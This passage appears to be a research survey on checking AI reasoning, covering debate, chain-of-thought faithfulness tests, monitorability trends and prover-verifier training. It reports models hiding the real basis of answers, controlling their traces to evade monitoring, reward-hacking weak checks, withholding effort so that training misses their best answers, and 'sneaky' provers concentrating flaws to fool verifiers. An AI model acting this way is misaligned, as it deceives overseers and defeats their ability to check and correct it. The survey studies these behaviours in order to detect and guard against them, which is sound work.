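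In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answers less often after seeing the critic's opinion, which it treated as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests testing whether a critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims, before relying on it.

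In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the second model, called the verifier, chooses what to examine. The prover answers a multiple-choice science question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the most suspicious sub-claim. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The last two columns of the table are approximate values derived from the published accuracy figures.

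| Prover and verifier | Answers reported | Reported answers that were right | Wrong answers held back | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | about 46% | about 16% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | about 95% | about 46% |

The Claude pair accepted about half of the wrong answers. The GPT pair rejected nearly all of them, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the answers that some weaker pairs accepted were no more accurate than those they rejected, or were less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the sub-claims.

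Human judges may make better use of a debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with 507 people and questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, though they still got about four in ten answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This comparison can overstate the benefit of debate, since an adviser in practice may choose the answer it believes. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the models choose their own positions. They also cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize, so a stronger opponent may also face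 flaws that are harder to find.

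## Whether the written trace is the reasoning that produced the answer

Spot checks, formal checkers and debate opponents all examine the argument a model has written, but none of them shows whether that argument is why the model gave its answer. This doesn't matter if a reader uses the trace as a proof, because a valid argument from true facts has a true conclusion however the model reached it. But a trace used as a record of the model's methods or motives also has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats validity and faithfulness as separate things to measure.

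### A valid argument for a choice made otherwise

Suppose a company asks a model which of two laptops to buy for its staff. The battery must last ten hours and the weight must stay under 1.5 kg. The model writes that both laptops meet these requirements and that the company should buy A because it costs $900, while B costs $950. These facts are right, but the model actually picked A because it was listed first. If B had been listed first, the model would have recommended B and written that B's longer warranty is worth the extra $50.

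Spot checks can confirm that option A meets both requirements and costs less than option B, but not that price was the reason for the model's advice, or that the advice would be the same if the list were in a different order. Arguments for A and for B could both pass, because each uses true facts that the model selected.

If the company had asked for the cheapest laptop that meets both requirements, the model's motive would not matter, since only one answer is right and the argument proves it. The motive matters when the model also chooses the criteria, or when someone wants to predict what the model will do next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends research into reading models' traces for signs that they intend to misbehave. Such monitoring works only if the intent appears in the text.

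A faithful trace can still contain invalid reasoning. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and uses it to reach its answer, the trace accurately records a flawed argument.

### Adding a hint

Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they ask a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

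Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models with biasing cues of this kind in 2023. The models often gave plausible reasons for the biased answer without mentioning the cue. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering, have the same problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

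If the hinted answer, C, is wrong, a trace that argues for it from true facts must contain a flaw, which a spot check might find. If C is right, every step may be valid, so a spot check may find no flaw even though the trace misreports how the model reached its answer. Hint tests also cover only the influences that researchers think to plant. A trace may include every planted hint and still omit that the order of a list affected the answer.

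### Altering a step

Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes to test whether the models used them at all. Jia and Mu built on this work by altering one step in a model's correct multi-step answers, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could carry on as if the step were still correct, notice the mistake and fix it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

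| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The table gives the share of altered traces that ended in a wrong answer. With unaltered traces, Gemma answered 86.5% of the grade-school problems correctly, but only 57.9% of the hardest set. On easy problems, it mostly reached the right answer regardless of the altered step, so the written steps had little effect on its answers. It depended on them much more on hard problems.

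The three sets differ in difficulty, and only the grade-school problems had their numbers changed in the original runs. Jia and Mu therefore made the same kind of change to multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and the share of wrong answers rose to 64.5%. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

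The rates for the hardest set are probably too high. In a random sample, two human annotators found that Gemma had followed the altered step in 24% of those traces, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for grade-school math. It is much less clear how often models notice the alteration. Among the traces that recovered, the share labeled as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the labeling model's instructions.

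DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three with special training in reasoning, followed altered steps much less often, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty. All three models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

A model that ignores an altered step may still have written a faithful original trace. As Jia and Mu point out, it may have solved the problem internally and also written down a fair account of how. Their test measures whether the trace affects the answer, but not whether it describes the computation.

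### Cutting the trace short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

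The point at which a model settles on its answer depends mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled after writing 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude problems the model could already answer correctly with no trace. Including those would make the average point even earlier.

Many sentences after the boundary express doubt or recheck the result, although the answer rarely changes by then. They make the trace a misleading record of the reasoning, because they look like checks that could have changed the answer.

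To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a set of competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model had only damaged text in the "before" runs but still had the intact first part in the "after" runs. The later text also has some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

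Steps after the boundary can still be essential to a proof. A model might guess the right solution to an equation early on and spend the rest of the trace showing that there are no others. Those steps don't affect its answer, but the proof is incomplete without them. Scalena and colleagues found that stopping a model near the boundary cuts up to 55% of the text with little loss of accuracy, but the missing text may be the justification a verifier needs.

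### Which traces to count

Faithfulness scores also depend on which traces researchers include. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what happens to these scores when they count only the problems a model got right. They used arithmetic problems in which a program can edit one operation and compute what the answer should become. A model passes if its answer changes to the new correct value.

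Let C be 1 if the model's original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it passes the edit test. Counting only right answers changes the score by

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive if models tend to pass the test on the same problems that they get right.

Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones right. It passes the edit test on 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, so its pass rate over all problems is 60%. If passing and being right are unrelated within each half, the pass rate among right answers alone is about 66%. It is higher only because the right answers include more easy problems than hard ones.

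The gap was 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3, which was tested on 1,000 problems. Three other model deployments also scored higher when Pan and Pan counted only right answers. Differences in the number of operations per problem account for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest has no established explanation.

The bias can also go in the other direction. Jia and Mu also kept only questions the model answered correctly, but they counted how often a model follows a wrong step, which happens more on hard questions. Excluding the questions a model gets wrong removes mostly hard ones, so it may make traces look less influential than they are. The scoring method also affects the result. Pan and Pan cite a 2026 study by Young in which, on the same traces, a keyword rule gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4% and a language model acting as judge gave 69.7%, and switching between them reversed the ranking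 of models. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless readers know how the traces were selected and labeled.

### Whether a sensitive answer helps spot checks

If altering a step in the trace changes the answer, the answer depends on the text. A flaw that a spot check finds in such a trace is more likely to have affected the answer, and a reader has more reason to treat the trace as part of the explanation.

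This kind of sensitivity doesn't make flaws easier to find. Even if changing any step would change the answer, a wrong step may fail only its own check, like the wrong total on the restaurant bill.

For spot checks that rely on human judgment, an answer that changes when a step is altered is a bad sign, because the protocols described earlier need robust conclusions. But an unchanged answer isn't evidence of robustness either, because the model may have found it without using the argument.

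Knowing which steps influence the answer could still help a verifier choose which steps to check. Suppose the model settles on its answer at step 200 of 1,000, and the trace's only flaw is in the first 200 steps. Sampling only from those steps raises the share of failing checks from 0.1% to 0.5%, so 20 checks catch the flaw about 10% of the time instead of 2%. But this rule would miss every flaw after step 200, including flaws in steps that the proof needs, so it offers no guarantee against a prover that puts its flaws there.

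### The outlook for readable traces

Models write traces partly because they can do only a limited number of computational steps in producing each word. Nwadike and colleagues attribute this limit to the fixed number of layers that the input passes through. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from there. On a hard enough problem, the written steps are therefore part of the computation, which may be why Jia and Mu found that the steps matter more as problems get harder.

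The difficulty at which a model needs to write out its reasoning is changing quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In May, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts. It finds that written reasoning is currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but is under significant pressure. The report identifies more than twenty ways that current oversight methods of all kinds could get worse.

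Experts disagreed about whether companies will move to latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal state instead of in text. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, this move would eliminate one of the strongest current sources of oversight.

By December, AISI had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. AISI also found that recent models can control what appears in their traces better than earlier ones,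 which could help them evade monitoring.

A separate estimate roughly agrees with AISI's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time without a written trace. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

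The trend seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. The post also mentions a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times and so fits more computation steps into each word.

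AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that requires long reasoning, but according to 凤凰网 it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring usually means having one model review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. If the text becomes less informative, the reviewer will have to rely more on the actions.

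Unwritten reasoning would be less of a problem for spot checks on a proof. When Astra solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, a verifier can ask for a full argument afterward and check it, as a referee checks a mathematician's paper rather than the scratch work. Writing the argument takes extra computation because the model has already found the answer without it. If the model used shortcuts that would take too long to justify, as can also happen in debate, the verifier would have to reject even a correct answer.

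## Training models to write traces that survive random checks

A developer could train a model to write its arguments in a form suited to spot checks. The simplest training loop would work like this:

1. The model gets a problem and writes a complete trace.
2. The training software stores the trace, so the model can no longer change it.
3. The software picks places in the trace at random, and a checker examines the steps there.
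4. The model gets a reward if every check passes and a penalty if any check fails. Training then makes traces like the rewarded ones more likely.

### When bluffing stops paying

Suppose the model can't solve a problem. It can decline to answer, which earns nothing, or bluff by writing a trace with a flaw in it. Let p be the chance that the checks catch the flaw, G the gain if they miss it, and L the penalty if they catch it. A bluff earns (1 − p)G − pL on average, so bluffing is unprofitable if

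pL > (1 − p)G.

The penalty therefore has to be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain. The table gives this multiple for 20 checks by a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Share of checks that would fail (ε) | Chance that 20 checks catch the flaw (p) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 18% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.14 |
| 50% | over 99.999% | about a millionth |

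Amplification is useful even though a developer can make the penalty as large as they like, because honest traces are also penalized when the checker makes mistakes. The checker in the earlier worked example catches 75% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. With 20 checks, a 1,000-step trace with one flaw passes 35.3% of the time, and a sound trace passes 35.8% of the time. If the penalty is just large enough to make bluffing unprofitable, an honest trace earns about 1% of G on average, so the model has almost no reason to answer. In a format where ε is 10%, the flawed trace passes only 8% of the time, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter bluffing, and an honest trace earns about 30% of G on average.

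Rare, large penalties also make the training signal noisy. With p = 2% and a penalty of 60 times the gain, a bluff loses 0.22 times the gain on average, but 98% of bluffs earn the full reward. It takes about 1,500 bluffs for the random error in the estimated average loss to shrink to the size of the loss itself. With p = 88% and a penalty equal to the gain, about one bluff is enough.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested audits during the training of models that write programs. The reward came from a weak automatic check, which the models could learn to hack by writing programs that passed without solving the task. A stronger verifier could audit only some of the programs that passed. With programs audited at random, 46% to 56% of programs late in training were hacks. With whole groups of answers audited at random, 36% to 52% were. Auditing the groups with the lowest pass rates brought hacking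 on LeetCode programming problems close to zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many audits.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. When a caught hack received only the reward that matched the stronger verifier's verdict, auditing the low-pass groups worked no better than auditing random ones. Only a harsher penalty removed the hacking. These audits judged whole programs rather than individual steps, but they show that random audits can leave cheating common even when each audit is reliable.

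### A reward that favors hidden flaws

The training loop above penalizes flaws, but it doesn't reward error amplification. For a model that makes mistakes, it does the opposite.

Suppose 30% of a model's traces contain one flaw and the model can't identify which ones. Each trace gets 20 random checks, earning G if it passes them all and losing G if it fails any. In an ordinary 1,000-step format, the checks rarely find the flaw, so the average reward is 0.99G. In a format where any flaw makes 10% of checks fail, the average reward is 0.47G. If the model can choose its format, training will push it toward the one where checks are less likely to find its mistakes.

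If the developer imposes the amplifying format instead, the same checks give the model a much stronger incentive to be accurate. Replacing a flawed trace with a sound one then raises the model's reward by about 1.76G, compared with 0.04G in the ordinary format. So the developer has to reward the format separately or fix it in advance. Rewarding it separately requires a way to tell whether a format exposes flaws, and one source of evidence is a second prover that tries to hide flaws.

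### Training against a prover that cheats

Prover-verifier games use this idea by training one model to write convincing solutions and another to tell right solutions from wrong ones. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework for yes-or-no questions. The verifier gets a reward for answering correctly, and the prover gets one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no.

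The result depends on who chooses a strategy first and when the verifier sees the problem. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain none. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule, it can adopt the rule "always give this answer" and ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier must choose its rule before seeing the problem, and the prover then adapts to that rule, an equilibrium is always a complete and sound protocol, provided such a protocol exists for that verifier.

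The verifier announces how it will check, the prover writes the trace, and the verifier then picks random places to check. With this order, the prover can still commit to a trace before the checks.

In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares with a plus sign somewhere in it. The verifier had to identify the color of the plus but could see only part of the image, so the prover sent a message indicating where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every claim the verifier accepted was still true. When they optimized the messages directly, 99% of the accepted claims were true. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover had learned to trust it, and none of the claims it accepted under the same attacks were true.

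Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to grade-school math at OpenAI. A single large model played two roles, depending on its instructions. As the "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convincing. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned one for solutions that were wrong and convincing. The verifier was a smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had two phases:

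1. The verifier trained from scratch on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, with the known answers as labels.
2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning to get higher scores from that verifier in both roles.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

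The readable solutions were less often correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. But the more accurate model's solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

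The most relevant result for spot checks is how the sneaky prover's flaws changed during training. In early rounds, its solutions often had several obvious mistakes. Later ones had subtler flaws, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of each solution. The lowest score stayed very low, so GPT-4 still detected a flaw somewhere, but the average score rose. Training had concentrated the flaws in fewer places, which is the reverse of error amplification. Because the verifier read each solution in full, training didn't specifically reward the helpful prover for using a format that would have prevented this concentration.

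Training went worse with a different reward, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers had developed different styles, which let the verifier recognize the sneaky prover without checking the math. In another version, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right, and its accuracy eventually fell below 20% in early rounds. The simple loop at the start of this section has the same weakness if the reward depends only on an unreliable checker's approval.

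### Separating the solver from the writer

The legibility tax may exist because one model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller verifier. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong solutions convincing, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving that answer.

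The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7B-chat, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated ones 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3% of the problems right.

The comparison probably understates how well the ordinary game can do. Its prover couldn't reason before writing the proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, though these generally became shorter and more structured.

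This division has a clear advantage for spot checks because the solver can reason in any format and only the translator has to learn the checkable one. When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to justify the wrong answer, so a good format should expose the error. But if the solver reached a right answer by a shortcut it can't justify, the translator has to find the missing argument itself to write a valid proof.

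### A fixed verifier with a mathematical guarantee

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train only the prover. The verifier is a hand-written program, proved sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to get the verifier to accept a proof that the answer is right. Its success rate is an average over a collection of questions. If it succeeds on 96% of them, the other 4% end in rejection, and a wrong answer almost never passes.

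The experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. As proof, it also outputs −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model output 3 instead, no pair of integers would make the left side equal 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

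Amit and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdict | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, but proving an answer was much harder than giving it. Reinforcement learning helped slowly, and one run took four million iterations. It also requires a model that can already write some acceptable proofs, since it updates the model only after an accepted proof. If a model writes an acceptable proof once in a million attempts and each training batch has 2,048 attempts, only about one batch in 490 would contain a proof to learn from.

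This approach covers only questions for which someone can write a sound verifier. Chen and colleagues note that the approach trains models on computations that already have interactive proofs, so it doesn't extend what a verifier can check. Replacing the verifier program with a frozen language model would lose the guarantee because, as Sedoc and colleagues point out, such a model doesn't automatically meet the conditions for soundness.

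### Learning which questions to ask

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well and let it exchange several messages with the prover. In their main game, the verifier minimizes its worst-case error on true claims plus its worst-case error on false ones. Ordinary training minimizes average error, which can be low even if the verifier is easy to fool on a few inputs. They prove that the prover's and verifier's strategies form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first.

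Finding this equilibrium is the hard part. A training set doesn't contain every input, so low error on its examples doesn't guarantee low error on the worst-case input. The experiments therefore use approximations instead.

One task was to tell whether two small graphs (networks of points) are the same apart from the labels on their points. In a simple protocol, the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. This random check works only if the verifier can send a message. The trained verifiers learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly when messages went in both directions, but performance didn't improve in the single-message version of the game.

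The other task was closer to realistic use. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and the two had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle planted bug. The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone and reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety. They add that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least some of the time, a skill that could transfer to misleading people.

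Zhang and colleagues ask whether earlier methods' guarantees cover every strategy a prover might use or only average error. For the methods above, the answer differs between the theory and the trained models.

| Method | Verifier | Soundness in theory | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Learned | Against every prover, at an exact equilibrium | Further attacks on a frozen verifier |
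| Kirchner and colleagues | Learned | Against provers from the same model family | A few kinds of trained attacker |
| Kim and Lee | Learned | Against every prover, at an exact equilibrium | The sneaky translator used in training |
| Amit and colleagues | Fixed program | Against every prover, always | None needed for soundness |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learned | Against every prover, near an equilibrium | Average accuracy and repeated failures on test items |

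There is no proof that a learned verifier's training has reached the equilibrium, so its measured soundness holds only for the attacks researchers tried. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in a model family.

No published experiment appears to train a model for error amplification itself. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) sounds similar but amplifies a model's chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right writes 20 correct steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If a reliable verifier lets it retry each step until it is right, it needs only about 40 step attempts in total. But the verifier has to check every step, and the method doesn't make flaws easier to find by sampling. UK AISI lists finding good protocols for training a prover as an open problem.

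### Whether training could discover an amplifying format

The case for a learned format starts from the fact that a consistent trace is easier to write honestly than dishonestly. An honest prover can restate a result in several ways and connect it to several later steps, and all of these statements will agree because they are true, whereas a dishonest prover has to make every one of them agree with something false. If a verifier came to distrust traces without such connections, the helpful prover would gain much more from adding them than the sneaky prover would.

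Limits on what the verifier can read may also shape the format. The verifier in the plus-sign experiment could see only part of each image, and the prover learned to send coordinates. A developer could similarly let a verifier read only 20 random steps of a long trace. If some format makes sound checking possible under that limit, then by Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem, an equilibrium of their game has to be a valid proof system. The format wouldn't have to be as demanding as a PCP, because holding ε at 10% would be enough for most purposes.

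But redundant steps can agree with each other and still lead to a wrong answer. In the egg problem, suppose the model misreads the 16 eggs as 61. It writes that 61 − 3 − 4 = 54 eggs are left, checks that 54 + 3 + 4 = 61, multiplies 54 by $2 to get $108, and confirms that $108 divided by $2 is 54. All four equations are true, and adding 50 more like them would not expose the mistake, because only a check against the question would fail.

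In a PCP, the prover can't escape detection this way. Each check tests a random sum of equations, and any given constraint from the claim itself appears in about half of these sums. To get the same effect in prose, many steps would have to depend directly on each fact in the question, and the verifier would have to compare each step it checks with the question.

Elimelech and colleagues propose training models to find the source of the inconsistency when a check fails and revise the reasoning it affects. Their experiments used only models without this training. The training would make honest models more reliable, but a dishonest model could use the same skill to make every other statement consistent with a false one.

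Error-correcting codes avoid this problem, but they are hard to learn from rewards. The table of sums described earlier shows why. Suppose a model has to write the sum, modulo 2, of 500 bits, and the reward depends on whether the sum is right. If the model gets each bit right 90% of the time, the sum is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. At 99% per bit, the sum is right 50.002% of the time, and at 99.9%, 68% of the time. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore barely changes the reward, so training gets almost no signal until the model is nearly perfect.

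The self-proving models provide the closest experimental evidence. Their proofs were only two numbers, yet a model that almost always gave the right answer proved it just 60% of the time. Writing out intermediate steps raised this to 96%, and a model could likewise write a running sum bit by bit. But Amit and colleagues also derive a bound on how many training examples are enough, and it grows with the square of the proof's length, so a proof ten times as long may need 100 times as many examples. The bound rests on assumptions that real neural networks don't meet, and training may need fewer. Still, it suggests that encodings much longer than the original argument may be hard to learn. For formal arguments, ordinary software can write the encoding, so a model doesn't need to learn it.

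Another disadvantage of prose is that a wrong argument can be worded almost the same as a right one. Changing "at most" to "at least" can ruin a proof, while two valid proofs of one theorem may hardly share a sentence. In the table of sums, by contrast, any two different assignments disagree on half of the entries, so a verifier can soon tell them apart. Programs have the same weakness as prose. In the code experiment by Hammond and Adam-Day, the median planted bug changed only seven characters.

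Despite these objections, a format could still be useful for narrow work such as bookkeeping, scheduling and unit conversions, which have many exact relationships that a trace could state and a program could test. But the objections make it unlikely that rewards for passing random checks would lead a model to such a format unaided. Even if a format exposed most flaws, training would push a dishonest prover toward the few kinds that the format missed.

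### A test with planted flaws

An experiment could measure amplification directly, without waiting for a complete training method. It would start with problems for which a program can judge every step, so that the results don't depend on a checker's mistakes:

1. Write correct traces of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps in the format under test, and in an ordinary format for comparison.
2. Plant one flaw in each trace that makes its conclusion false.
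3. Give the trace to an adversarial model, which may rewrite anything except the question and the false conclusion. Its reward rises as fewer local checks fail.
4. Freeze the rewritten trace and run every possible check on it. The share that fails is ε.
5. Repeat with many kinds of flaw and many attempts, and record the lowest ε for each length, not only the average.

The conclusion must stay false, or the adversary could correct the flaw. The repair stage is also essential. In the earlier trace of 1,000 purchases, a wrong subtraction made about 60% of the budget checks fail, but an adversary could replace it with a misread price, which none of those checks detect.

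How ε changes with length matters more than its value at any one length. The table shows three possible outcomes. The number in parentheses is how many random checks would give a 99% chance of catching the flaw.

| Steps in the trace | No amplification | Partial amplification | Full amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (459) | 10% (44) | 10% (44) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (4,603) | 3.2% (144) | 10% (44) |
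| 10,000 | 0.01% (about 46,000) | 1% (459) | 10% (44) |

In the middle column, ε shrinks with the square root of the trace's length. Such a format would lack the property that PCPs have, but it could still save a lot of work on long traces. Testing only at 100 steps would not be enough to distinguish partial from full amplification.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which asked models to judge proofs and locate errors, provides a precedent by plotting the accuracy of the 12 best models against proof length. All models did worse when the test contained only incorrect proofs, and some recognized that a proof was wrong but pointed to the wrong place. The proposed test would measure how many separate places reveal an error, rather than how well a reader finds it in a whole proof.

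The adversary's best attempt would give only an upper limit on the worst-case ε, because a better adversary might find a repair that makes even fewer checks fail. If 300 attempts all leave ε above 10%, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that adversary's attempts would get below 10%, but can conclude nothing about a different adversary. The adversary might also hold back, as in the exploration hacking that UK AISI describes, where a model avoids giving its best answer so that training can't reinforce it. This would make a weak format look sound.

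Researchers would also need to measure the format's drawbacks for honest provers, including longer traces, lower accuracy and false alarms. Once the program-checked version worked, they could give the same checks to people and models and count how many failures each group recognized. If checks became harder to judge as ε rose, some of the gain would disappear.

The lowest ε that the adversary reaches could then serve as a training reward for the model that writes the traces. Unlike a reward for passing checks, it would encourage the model to make flaws visible. The model would still tend to learn formats that defeat the particular adversary it trained against, so the final test would need new adversaries and kinds of flaw that neither model had seen.
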